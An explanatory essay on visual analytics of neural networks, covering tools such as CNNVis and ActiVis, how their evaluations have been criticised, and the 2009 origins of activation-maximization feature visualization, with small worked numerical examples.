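# Visual analytics of machine learning models and the place of feature visualization

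## What visual analytics of learned models covers

Visual analytics is a field of computing that combines automated analysis with interactive displays to help people reason about data too large or complex to read directly. Its founders had intelligence analysts and emergency services in mind. Since about 2016, a growing number of researchers in the field have turned to machine learning models, which pose much the same problem because a trained neural network is a long list of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal how the network does its task. Their tools let people examine a model's training data, the course of its training, its inner workings and its predictions. These tools can use feature visualization, which shows what a part of a network responds to by presenting inputs that activate that part strongly. Whether producing such visualizations counts as visual analytics depends on the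 definition, and the two standard definitions differ.

Visual analytics came out of American counter-terrorism. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security chartered a National Visualization and Analytics Center and asked it for a research agenda. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published the agenda a year later as *Illuminating the Path*, edited by Cook and Thomas (2005). *Illuminating the Path* defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". The definition emphasizes reasoning. The panel that wrote it was thinking of people who piece together travel patterns, telephone calls and immigration records, much of it incomplete and some of it deceptive, while agencies collect such material faster than anyone can analyse it.

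*Visual Analytics*, a chapter from the later European research project VisMaster, defines visual analytics more specifically, saying that it "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualisations" so that people can understand, reason and decide on the basis of very large datasets. The 2005 definition would include an interactive chart with no algorithm behind it, as long as somebody reasons with it. VisMaster's definition also requires a computing step, such as a clustering method or a fitted model. Both definitions require interaction, which an algorithm that produces a picture for a printed page doesn't provide by itself.

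### The working loop

VisMaster describes visual analytics as a loop that an analyst can start in two ways. After cleaning and transforming the data, the analyst can run an automated method, view a visualization of the resulting model, change a parameter and run the method again. Or the analyst can explore the data visually, form a hypothesis and check it with an automated analysis. Most real work alternates between the two, which gives the analyst a chance to catch misleading intermediate results early.

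Suppose a developer has a classifier that keeps mistaking one species of bird for another. The computer collects the misclassified photographs and places similar ones together on a display. The developer looks at one dense cluster, sees that nearly every bird in it is on water, and suspects that the classifier is relying on the water. To check, she looks at how it classifies photographs of the same species on land. If the errors persist, the water was not the cause, or not the only one, and she returns to the display to look for another explanation.

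People often skip that last step. An analyst who collects only pictures that fit a favourite explanation, for example, is using the tools without the reasoning. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory panel devoted much of its chapter on reasoning to this step, advising analysts to keep considering rival explanations, look for evidence that supports one and refutes another, and ask themselves, "If I were wrong, how would I know?"

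A static chart can start this process but can't continue it. The same book's chapter on display design, *Visual Representations and Interaction Technologies*, describes an analysis session as a dialogue between analyst and data. It lists the uses of interaction: filtering the data, changing how the data map onto colours and positions, moving around in the view, and a looser activity of comparing, annotating and testing hypotheses that the panel admitted nobody understood well. In a printed chart, the person who made it has already made all of these choices for the reader. Interaction also has to be fast. Linked highlighting has to follow the mouse within about a tenth of a second to seem immediate, a simple click should produce its result within about a second, and after roughly ten seconds of a complex search the user needs some sign that the machine is still working. Tools for large networks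 have trouble meeting these limits, and some have to compute their results in advance.

In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave designers what became a standard rule: overview first, then zoom and filter, then details on demand. With massive data, the overview hides the interesting patterns, and the user doesn't know where to zoom. VisMaster therefore put computation first: "Analyse first, show the important, zoom/filter, analyse further, details on demand". A network with thousands of neurons needs the same approach, because no screen can show them all legibly and a person or an algorithm has to choose which to show.

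### What there is to inspect in a network

A toy network reads a strip of five grey pixels with brightnesses 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One computing element, or *neuron*, subtracts the leftmost pixel's brightness from its right neighbour's and outputs the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. Three more neurons do the same for the other three pairs of neighbouring pixels. These four neurons form a *channel* because they apply the same filter at different positions. Their outputs, or *activations*, are 0, 0.8, 0 and 0. The 0.8 marks where the strip turns from dark to bright, so this is a rising channel. A falling channel, which subtracts the right brightness from the left, has the activations 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. The eight neurons form a *layer* because they read the same input and pass their outputs to the next stage.

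The next stage here is a single output neuron. It multiplies the sum of the rising channel by 2 and the sum of the falling channel by −1, then adds the results to get 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. The 2 and the −1 are *weights*, as are the numbers inside the filters, and training adjusts them. If the right answer was 1, the squared error is 0.09. The direction to move each weight comes from a *gradient*, the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes. The gradient of the error with respect to the rising channel's weight is 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. It is positive, so lowering that weight a little lowers the error.

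One can also take gradients with respect to the input. The neuron at the dark-to-bright step outputs the third pixel minus the second, so its gradient over the five pixels is (0, −1, 1, 0, 0). Brightening the third pixel and darkening the second therefore increases the activation. Activation maximization, the optimization method behind most feature visualization, repeats this kind of step many times on a whole image.

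Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, listed the parts of a network that a tool can display. Their list, slightly regrouped, fits the toy example:

| Object | In the five-pixel network | Common display |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two channels of four neurons, feeding one output neuron | Diagram of nodes and links |
| Weights | The filter values, the 2 and the −1 | Colour or thickness of the links; pictures of filters |
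| Activations | 0, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | Matrix or heatmap |
| Gradients | 0.48 for a weight; (0, −1, 1, 0, 0) for the pixels | Heatmap |
| Embeddings | The eight activations as one point in space | Scatter plot |
| Training metrics | The error, 0.09 for this strip, over the whole run | Line chart |

In the embedding row, an *embedding* is a strip's eight activations treated as the coordinates of a point in eight-dimensional space. People can't see eight dimensions, or the thousands in a real layer, so tools use *dimensionality reduction*, which computes two coordinates for every point so that strips with similar activations tend to lie close together. Principal component analysis projects the points onto the flat plane along which they spread out most. t-SNE, another popular method, tries to keep near neighbours close together instead of using a flat projection. For the toy network,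 the plot would ideally show a separate cluster of strips for each position where the brightness jumps.

These plots are easy to over-read. The axes may have no meaning, the quality of the picture depends on the algorithm, and t-SNE is sensitive to settings the user picks, as Hohman and colleagues warned. A cluster that disappears when a setting changes is poor evidence about the network. The method is still versatile. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, used it on three image-classification datasets to show how a network's representations of different inputs relate to each other and how its neurons relate to each other.

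### An early case

People were drawing neural networks well before deep learning. Hinton diagrams show the weights as a matrix of marks, bond diagrams use triangles of different sizes, and by the early 2000s at least one interactive tool let users change the training parameters and watch the network adapt. In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005) criticized these displays for showing the network in isolation from the data it was supposed to process. They also objected to showing raw weights, because a large weight into a hidden neuron (one between input and output) has little effect if the weight out of it is close to zero.

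Their own tool started from the data. In one demonstration, the network classified points in an MRI scan of a head as brain or non-brain, using each point's brightness, its position, the brightness of its neighbours and how sharply the brightness changed there. When the user clicked on a point in the scan, the tool redrew the network for that point. Position and brightness mattered most for a point outside the brain, while almost every input except the sharpness of change mattered for a point inside it. A drawing of the weights alone could not have shown this difference.

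To rank the inputs over a whole set of data, Tzeng and Ma adapted an older formula. With $w_{ij}$ as the weight from input $i$ to hidden neuron $j$, and $w_{jo}$ as the weight from there to the output, the share of input $i$ in neuron $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{|w_{ij}\,w_{jo}|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}\,w_{jo}|}$$

and the importance of an input is the sum of its shares over all hidden neurons, scaled so that the importances add up to 1. For selected data they also corrected the incoming weights for the average size of each input. The formula has an oddity, though. The outgoing weight $w_{jo}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the ranking ends up ignoring the very thing they had criticized others for ignoring.

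To measure the importance of hidden neurons, Tzeng and Ma instead passed the average of the selected data through the network and compared how much each hidden neuron output. In a network that picked out the boundaries in the scan, four hidden neurons looked unimportant by this measure. Deleting them reduced the computation needed for classification by 15 percent and changed the result by about 0.5 percent. This example follows the loop from a display to a guess to a test of the guess, although on a network small enough to draw in full.

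### Two ways of dividing the field

Hohman and colleagues surveyed this work in 2018, organizing it by the questions a journalist would ask (who, what, when, where, why and how). Of the 38 representative works they tabulated, only Tzeng and Ma's is from before 2014.

*Why* covers understanding a model, debugging it, choosing between models and teaching. *Who* covers model developers, people who apply ready-made models, and complete beginners. *What* covers the objects listed in the table above, and *how* covers the displays and methods, including algorithms for attribution (scoring which parts of an input contributed to an output) and for feature visualization. *When* is during or after training. *Where* covers the application areas and the research communities, which were then publishing in conferences, preprints and company blogs.

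One of their examples shows how the questions fit together. Researchers who had trained a network to predict population from satellite images wanted to know whether it had learned anything sensible (why). After training (when), they laid a translucent heatmap of the errors over the satellite pictures (how). Three of the places with large errors were an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World, which are full of buildings and signs of activity but have no official residents. These errors are evidence that the network had learned what settlement looks like from above, which is most of what it could be expected to do without a population register. An error score alone would have counted them only as failures.

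*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) has a wider scope. It covers 259 papers, drawn from the main visualization venues between 2010 and 2020 and from some earlier works, and sorts them by the stage of the machine learning process they serve.

Thirty-seven papers address the stage *before* model building and concern the quality of the data and of the input properties that a model uses. OoDAnalyzer, for example, detects samples that the training data cover poorly, which are a common reason for a model to perform badly in use. It arranges them in a grid among ordinary samples so that an expert can work out what makes them unusual.

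Another 78 papers deal with the stage *during* model building, which in this scheme includes understanding, diagnosing and steering a model. DGMTracker, for example, helps experts find out why a generative model (one that produces new images or other data) failed to train. Training a network produces far more curves than anyone can read, so the tool draws a sample that keeps both the outliers and the main trend. It then estimates how much other neurons contributed to the neurons that went wrong, so experts can trace a failure back through the network.

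The remaining 144 papers cover techniques used *after* model building. TextFlow, for instance, takes the topics a model has found in a collection of texts and draws them as a river whose branches appear, merge, split and end over time.

Yuan and colleagues say the tools in that last group leave out a model's internal workings, so the group's size doesn't show how many papers look inside finished networks. TextFlow, for example, is for users who want to learn about the texts rather than the model. Papers on understanding how a model works are in the middle group, and there are 30 of them, under an eighth of the total. The two surveys also define the stages differently. Hohman and colleagues place ActiVis, an interactive system for inspecting a network's activations, "after training". Yuan and colleagues place it "during model building" because they regard a model as still under construction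 while its developers are trying to understand it.

### Visualization for machine learning, and the reverse

TextFlow illustrates a confusion of names that is common in this literature. Researchers use VIS4ML for visualization that helps people understand machine learning models, and ML4VIS for machine learning that supports visualization or data analysis. A useful test is what the user learns about by using the tool. It is VIS4ML if the user learns about the model, and ML4VIS if the user learns about the data, such as sales figures or a news archive, even when the tool relies on a sophisticated model.

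The second kind of work is larger. In *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) searched the visualization venues for 2016 to 2022 and found 555 papers related to machine learning. Only 180 remained after they removed the ML4VIS papers, so about two-thirds of the papers that combined visualization with machine learning were about something other than explaining a model. Their rule would probably also have excluded many of the papers in Yuan and colleagues' "after" group.

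Language models have added to the ML4VIS side. *A Review on Large Language Models for Visual Analytics* (2025) covers systems in which a language model interprets data, generates text or other media, and converses with the analyst. Its focus is on using language models for analysis rather than on tools for inspecting them.

### How the scope has grown

When Hohman and colleagues wrote, most of the work was about images and convolutional networks, and tools for text models and image generators were only beginning to appear. Wang and colleagues made a further cut, mainly of papers that dealt with a model's architecture or settings and not with data, which left 143 papers. Of these, 81 concern deep learning and 62 concern older kinds of model or methods that suit any model. The inputs include tables, sequences, image-like arrays, graphs and mixtures of these. The tasks Wang and colleagues list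 include presenting, exploring, assessing and comparing data, as well as generating new data and improving existing data, both of which can change the model.

At least in the visualization community, research has focused more on models' outputs and performance than on their mechanisms. *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 papers from the main IEEE visual analytics and visualization conferences of 2010 to 2024 and classifies 331 of their figures by the aspect of the model they show. Model outputs feature in 93.8 percent of the papers, and evaluating performance is a purpose of 69.5 percent. Ordinary statistical charts are the most common type of display. Work on mechanism, meaning a model's structure and its internal state while it runs, became more common after 2017 but has declined in recent years,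 even though these papers receive disproportionately many citations per year.

The drop deserves some caution. A language model did most of the classifying, and when Wu and colleagues compared its labels with their own hand coding, agreement scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The conferences published only 11 to 16 relevant papers a year after 2016, so two or three papers can change the trend. The corpus also excludes machine learning venues. Hohman and colleagues noted in 2018 that the algorithms for attribution and feature visualization came from the AI and computer vision communities, so a decline at visualization conferences may only mean that people who study the insides of networks are publishing elsewhere.

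## CNNVis and ActiVis, two interactive systems for inspecting networks

CNNVis (2016) and ActiVis (2017) let people look inside a network. Both fit VisMaster's stricter definition of visual analytics, because a program clusters or averages the activations, and the user explores the result and can change what the program computes. CNNVis lays out a whole convolutional network with pictures of what its neurons respond to. ActiVis has no such pictures, but its users can pick examples and see which neurons respond to them. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (2018), an early overview of the field, presents the two systems side by side.

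### How CNNVis fits a network on one screen

In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) describe building CNNVis at Tsinghua University with six deep learning researchers, whom they met every two weeks for a year. The researchers' usual software printed the training loss and gradients, but it didn't show what a neuron did for different kinds of image or how neurons worked together. When a training run failed, they had to rely on trial and error. A diagram with one node per neuron, like Tzeng and Ma's, didn't help either, because a large network can have millions of links.

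CNNVis draws groups instead. It first groups neighbouring layers, then clusters the neurons in each layer by their average activation on each class of training image. For neuron $n$ and a class $c$ with $N_c$ training images $s_1, \dots, s_{N_c}$, the average is

$$\bar a_n(c) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} a_n(s_j)$$

With ten classes, every neuron gets ten averages, and a standard clustering algorithm groups neurons with similar averages. This assumes that such neurons have similar roles, which won't always be true. A neuron that responds to wheels and one that responds to windscreens would both have high averages for cars and trucks and low averages for animals, so they could share a cluster. Users can correct the grouping by hand. One of the researchers found a neuron for a patch of colour among neurons for stripes and dragged it into a cluster of colour neurons.

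CNNVis draws each cluster as a large rectangle packed with small image patches. To choose the patches for a neuron, it runs a large set of them, taken for instance from the training images, through the network and keeps the five that activate the neuron most strongly. It shows the top one and lets the user flip through the others. Patches are larger for more important neurons, by whatever measure of importance the user has chosen. These dataset examples are the simplest form of feature visualization, since the program only has to search for them.

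Liu and colleagues knew about activation maximization but objected to how people displayed its results, as a grid of pictures that doesn't show which classes a neuron matters for or how neurons interact. So CNNVis lets users switch from image patches to a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each class, coloured by average activation.

CNNVis also groups the links between clusters. For each pair of clusters, it averages the positive and negative weights separately, because weights of 0.6 and −0.6 would otherwise average to zero, as if the clusters had no connection. It then finds the strongest link, collects the links of about the same strength, and looks among them for a *bicluster*, a set of input clusters that each connect to every cluster in a set of output clusters. It routes these links through a small node drawn between the layers. If a bicluster joins four input clusters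 to three output clusters, its twelve links become seven bundles, four going into the node and three coming out. CNNVis repeats this with the strongest remaining links and hides the weak ones unless the user asks for them.

The team had first tried bundling lines by their position on the screen. This reduced clutter, but the experts found it useless for analysis because the bundles mixed links of very different weights.

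### A failed training run

One of the six researchers, called E3 in the paper, had a network that classified small colour photographs into ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. It had ten convolutional layers and misclassified about 11.3 percent of the test images. E3 then built a variant with a different output function and a different measure of error, but its loss stopped falling at about 2.0, when the network was still far from a useful accuracy. He printed many values during training to find out why, and eventually gave up.

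In CNNVis, he first coloured the links by how much each weight was changing relative to its size. Below the top two layers the links were barely visible, so those weights had almost stopped changing. He then recoloured the links by the weights themselves and saw that the overwhelming majority were negative. In the activation matrix, some clusters contained only neurons with zero activation on every class. Higher layers had a larger share of these neurons.

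These neurons, like those in the five-pixel example, output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, a rule called ReLU. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 and 0.2, with weights of −0.4 and −0.3. The sum is −0.26, so the output is 0. A slight change to either weight leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the weights. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, a layer with mostly negative weights produces mostly zeros, whatever the layer below outputs.

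E3 added batch normalization, which rescales the values going into the neurons so that they are no longer mostly negative. The retrained network had an error of 9.43 percent.

This case completes VisMaster's loop and ends in a changed model. But the successful retraining is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks. Batch normalization helps training in general, and Liu and colleagues themselves describe normalization as a way to speed up training and make it less likely to get stuck, so it might have worked even if E3 had been wrong about the cause. Better evidence is that E3 checked the summed inputs to the silent neurons and found them always negative. The paper doesn't explain why the weights had become negative.

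E3 skipped the image patches in this diagnosis because a network that has failed to train hasn't learned features worth looking at. The patches were more useful in another session, in which a colleague, E2, compared networks of different depths. He looked for "impure" clusters, whose patches come from several classes, and found many more in the top layer of a seven-layer network than in that of a ten-layer one. He took this as a sign that the shallower network had trouble telling cars from trucks. But its error was only 0.6 percentage points higher, so the impurity may matter less than it appears to in the display.

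### Comparing groups of examples in ActiVis

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) based *ActiVis* on how more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook worked. Some liked to follow individual examples they knew well. A developer working on ride requests, for instance, would check that the model recognized "Let's take a cab". Others preferred to compare groups, because they worked with billions of rows of numbers and a single row means little to a person. ActiVis shows individual examples and groups in the same matrix, where each column is a neuron in a chosen layer and each row is one example or the average of a group. Darker circles mean stronger activations. The user can define a group by almost any property, including the true class, the predicted class or a word in the text.

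The computation is a matrix product. Let $A$ have a row for each example and a column for each neuron. Let $S$ have a row for each example and a column for each group, with a 1 where the example belongs to the group and a 0 where it doesn't. Then $S^{T}A$ gives the sum of each neuron's activations over each group, and dividing these sums by the group sizes gives the average activations. This takes roughly as long as testing the model.

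Suppose a network mistakes some dogs for other animals, and an engineer compares two groups of dog photographs on three neurons in the last hidden layer. She can work out the first three rows below from the matrix. The weights are assumed for the argument.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified dogs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Misclassified dogs | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
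| Difference | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Weight into the "dog" score | −2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Effect on the "dog" score | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |

Neuron 2 stands out in the matrix because it has by far the largest difference, but with these weights it hardly affects the result. Neuron 1 lowers the "dog" score four times as much, yet its two circles would look nearly the same in the matrix. Even with a large weight, neuron 2 might not be causing the errors. For example, it may respond to snouts, and the misclassified dogs may mostly be facing away from the camera. Its low activation would then reflect the pose, while other neurons might be causing the errors.

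To test the hypothesis, the engineer can set neuron 2 to 0.7 for the misclassified photographs, leave the other neurons unchanged and count how many predictions change to "dog". With the weights in the table, the score would rise by only 0.05 on average. She should also repeat the comparison on new photographs, because in a layer with hundreds of neurons a few will differ between any two groups by chance. ActiVis, as Kahng and colleagues describe it, displays activations but doesn't let the user set them, so she would have to run the experiment elsewhere.

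Averages can also hide differences within a group. The misclassified dogs would average 0.2 on neuron 2 if two out of every seven had a normal 0.7 and the other five had 0, but neuron 2 couldn't explain the errors on those two. One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than the averages. The team tried adding variances and distributions, but others warned that these might mislead as well. The team settled on a second view, a t-SNE plot with a dot for every example. Pointing at a row in the matrix highlights that group's dots, and clicking a dot adds the example to the matrix as a new row.

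### Susan and the golf ball

Kahng and colleagues show how the views work together through a fictional user, Susan. She has trained a network to sort questions into six categories, such as locations, numbers and descriptions, using a public collection of 5,500 questions. The six categories have clearly different patterns in the matrix for the last hidden layer, but they overlap in the t-SNE view, which makes her suspect errors.

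A third panel lists individual questions, with the misclassified ones on the right. Many of these ask for a number, and their border colour shows that the network classified them as requests for a description. Susan adds two correctly classified and two misclassified questions to the matrix and finds that their patterns are very different. She then reads the misclassified questions and sees that many begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", which is also how people usually ask for a description.

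She groups all the questions that start with "What is". The group's row in the matrix looks random, so she concludes that the network may not have learned to tell different kinds of "What is" question apart. She then trains new models that take in longer runs of words, but the story does not include their results.

Her last inference is doubtful. "What is" questions belong to several categories, so their average would mix several patterns even if the network separated the categories perfectly. A better test, which ActiVis would have allowed, was to split the group by true category and compare the "What is" questions about numbers with those asking for descriptions. Similar rows would have supported her explanation, and clearly different rows would have counted against it.

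### Getting it into use

ActiVis ran on FBLearner Flow, Facebook's internal platform for training models. A developer added three function calls to a model's code, and anyone who trained that model afterwards got a link to ActiVis with the results. To cope with the size of the data, the system computed activations in advance, and only for the layers the developer had selected. It displayed a sample of about 1,000 examples, to which users could add their own. New groups were available only after a delay, because the program had to load the dataset to identify the examples in them. Kahng and colleagues considered this acceptable because most users already knew which groups they wanted.

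*Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024), a survey, notes that many visual analytics systems built for a particular application never reach real-world use. ActiVis became available to users, but that doesn't show it was useful, and its paper doesn't report how many people used the tool or what they changed as a result.

### What the evaluations measured

Liu and colleagues evaluated CNNVis through case studies with members of the team that had helped design it. Three of the six experts co-wrote the paper, and expert E3 supplied the network. For ActiVis, three Facebook employees who work with text each had a 60-minute session. They answered questions about their work for about 20 minutes, then explored their own models while thinking aloud. "Bob", an engineer, learned where his model padded its inputs and which words strongly activated one of its layers. "Carol", a data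 scientist, noticed that some neurons never activated and that some very different texts produced similar patterns. She decided to change the training parameters, but Kahng and colleagues don't report whether that helped. They planned a longer study of the tool's effect on training.

Both evaluations show that experts can find things with these tools and like using them, but neither compares these experts with others who had the same problem and only their usual software.

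Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) found this pattern across the field in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, a close reading of 52 papers on visualization for machine learning, including those on CNNVis and ActiVis. Every paper relied on case studies or usage scenarios in which someone reaches an insight. In 27 papers, someone changed a model or its data because of an insight, and in 15 an expert did so. Only 19 described or measured the effect of a change, and only eight tested how well users performed.

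CNNVis is one of the stronger papers by this standard, since an expert made a change and the paper gives an error rate. (Subramonyam and Hullman describe the change as lowering the error by 9 percent, but 9.43 percent was the error that remained.)

Their main argument is that a successful case study is an existence proof. E3's session shows that CNNVis can help an expert fix a failed run, but showing that it helps on average would require many failed runs and a baseline of what experts do without it. Several of designers' habits make it even harder to generalize from case studies. Designers often consult the same few experts when they build a tool and when they evaluate it, so the tool may suit those people better than others. They demonstrate it on famous datasets, where they already know what there is to find. They also seldom report how long they searched for an example worth publishing,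 which would help readers estimate how often to expect such a success.

### What designers can reply

The best defense of these papers is that most are design studies, in which researchers work closely with a few experts on a real problem, build something that helps, and report what they learned. Subramonyam and Hullman accept this method as legitimate but object to papers that go on to make general claims. By that standard, the detailed account of E3's session is fine, but the same paper has no basis for claiming that CNNVis "enables more rapid iteration and faster convergence in model construction", because nobody measured the speed of iteration or convergence.

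Some designers defend small evaluations. The paper *iGAiVA* (2024), about a tool for text classification, includes a reply to reviewers, one of whom had wanted an evaluation beyond the single company involved. In the reply, the designers call this request unreasonable, say that the company is not a small one, and cite published advice that a design study should involve four or more experts. Their objection is understandable, since companies don't readily lend out their staff, but the size of a company has no bearing on whether a tool would work at another one. Meeting the field's usual standard also doesn't answer critics who think the standard is too low.

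Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) take a much more favourable view in a more recent survey, *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*. They coded 184 papers from the IEEE VIS conferences of 2016 to 2025. In 60.3 percent, users took concrete actions with the system, such as adjusting settings or correcting labels. Another 12.5 percent reported actions outside the system, 12 percent only envisioned actions, and 15.2 percent reported none. Xing and colleagues call their results "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. That seems too strong to me, because the numbers show that people act on what they see, but an action can also leave a model no better or make it worse.

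Controlled comparisons are possible but have their own problems. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several systems using only eight participants, all graduate students. The paper lists this small sample as a limit on how far the results generalize. Some participants misunderstood what data the new tool, SetMLVis, displayed, and accuracy on the first task was low. An experiment on CNNVis would need people who can diagnose a failed training run, time for them to learn the tool, and failed runs whose causes the experimenters already know.

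## Activation maximization in 2009, the first feature visualizations

CNNVis shows what a neuron responds to by selecting real image patches. Seven years earlier, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) had described a way to compute an image instead, which they called activation maximization.

"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" (2009) studied networks with several densely connected layers, a kind of network that researchers had only learned to train well in 2006. The first layer was easy to inspect because each of its neurons has one weight per pixel, so the weights can be displayed as an image. These images often look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits, and like edges in networks trained on photographs. A neuron in the second layer instead has one weight per first-layer neuron, and those weights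 have no natural arrangement as an image.

Erhan and colleagues considered looking for the real images that activate the deeper neuron most, but saw two difficulties. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and often only part of an image is responsible for the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a later survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), gives the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. The picture doesn't reveal whether the bird or the branch matters. Erhan and colleagues therefore dropped the restriction to real images and searched among all possible inputs.

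### Optimal stimuli before 2009

Neuroscientists had long described cells in the same way. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation. The stimulus that makes a cell respond most is its *optimal stimulus*. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) describes how later experimenters automated the search for it. One early method, ALOPEX, made random changes to a stimulus, measured which changes went with a higher firing rate in a frog's visual neurons, and adjusted the stimulus accordingly. Other groups used genetic algorithms, which recombine and mutate the most effective stimuli over several generations. A program can compute the gradient of an artificial network exactly, but experimenters can't do this for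 a living cell, so these methods estimate from noisy responses which changes to the stimulus will make the cell respond more.

The closest precursor is a mathematical paper by Berkes and Wiskott (2006), *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*. They studied model neurons whose response to an image $x$ is

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^{T}Hx + f^{T}x + c$$

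where the vector $f$ weights single pixels, the matrix $H$ weights products of pairs of pixels, and $c$ is a constant. They looked for the image with the largest response among all images of the same *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without some such limit the question often has no answer, because making the image more intense can raise the response forever.

The chosen norm affects the result. For a neuron that takes two pixels as input and outputs $x_1^2 + x_2$, the best input of norm 0.4 is (0, 0.4), which uses only the second pixel. At norm 5, two inputs are equally good, about (4.97, 0.5) and (−4.97, 0.5), and both rely almost entirely on the first pixel. Berkes and Wiskott usually set the norm to the average for the neuron's inputs, so that the result would be as intense as a typical image.

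For neurons trained on moving views of natural images, the optimal stimuli nearly always looked like small patches of stripes, similar to those that drive cells in the primary visual cortex. But Berkes and Wiskott warned that an optimal stimulus can be an atypical, artificial input, and that other stimuli may drive the neuron far more often. They also asked how far the optimal stimulus could change before the response fell below 80 percent of its maximum, which the stimulus alone does not show. One neuron kept 99.6 percent of its response when the stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, but dropped below 80 percent partway through a change of orientation.

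Erhan and colleagues presented activation maximization as new to the best of their knowledge. They don't cite Berkes and Wiskott's paper, which had already used the same objective. Berkes and Wiskott's solution depended on the quadratic formula, whereas the 2009 method works on a neuron at any depth, as long as a program can compute the gradient of its activation with respect to the input.

### The objective and the algorithm

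With $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$ as the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $j$, and $\theta$ as the network's weights, the method looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

The trained weights stay fixed, and only the image $x$ changes. Its norm must equal $\rho$, the average norm of the images in the dataset. Here "activation" means the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, before a function squashes it to a value between 0 and 1. The same image maximizes both the sum and the squashed value, because the function is always increasing. But the function flattens out near 1, so the gradient of the squashed value would shrink almost to zero as that value approached 1.

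A simple example is a neuron with two inputs and weights of 3 and 4, whose activation is $3x_1 + 4x_2$. Among inputs of norm 1, (1, 0) gives 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and two equal inputs of about 0.71 give 4.95. The maximum is at (0.6, 0.8), the weight vector divided by its length of 5, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For a first-layer neuron, activation maximization therefore recovers the filter that people were already displaying, apart from its scale. Because this answer is known in advance, it provides a useful check on the method.

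For deeper neurons no such formula is available, so Erhan and colleagues used *gradient ascent*:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to the norm $\rho$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly increases any more.

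For the two-input neuron, the gradient is always (3, 4). Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (1.3, 0.4), which is rescaled to about (0.96, 0.29). This raises the activation from 3 to 4.04, and the next two rounds raise it to 4.56 and 4.80, approaching the maximum of 5. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so step 2 has to be repeated each round. The process can also stop at a *local maximum*, where no small change to the image increases the activation, although a very different image would produce a higher one.

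The algorithm doesn't keep pixel values within the range of a real image. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting them to between 0 and 1 for the digits and got worse results. They decided that the restriction might not be necessary, since they wanted something like a filter. Their pictures show negative values as black and zero as grey, so the pictures shouldn't be mistaken for images that could have appeared in the network's data.

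### Nine random starts

Erhan and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers. A *deep belief network* learns a probability model of its training images one layer at a time and can generate new images. A *stacked denoising autoencoder* also learns one layer at a time, but each layer learns to restore an input corrupted with noise. The training data were 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, many of them artificially distorted, and 100,000 patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. The published pictures for the digits come from networks that had not yet been trained with labels.

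For each neuron, they ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer neuron is a complicated function that could have many local maxima. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or each of these neurons had one dominant pattern.

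Nine starts are fairly weak evidence that there is only one pattern. If a second pattern attracted a tenth of all starts, all nine would miss it 39 percent of the time. The starts were also similar to one another, so each search began in the same region of the space. Images of random pixels between 0 and 1 all have about the same average brightness, and as vectors they lie only about 41 degrees apart, while two random directions in a space of this size would be close to 90 degrees apart. Still, Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often converge on similar results in later networks too.

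The patterns grew more complex with depth. In the digit networks, some third-layer neurons had patterns resembling parts of digits or made-up digits. In the networks trained on natural patches, second-layer neurons of the deep belief network responded to gratings, and deeper neurons of the autoencoder responded to corners, among other things. The second-layer patterns changed the researchers' opinion of the deep belief network. Its first-layer filters looked poor, and someone who saw only those might have dismissed it as a bad model of natural images, but the second-layer patterns included clean edges and gratings. Visual analytics is meant to support this kind of reasoning, although these pictures were static grids in a technical report, the kind of display that CNNVis's designers later objected to.

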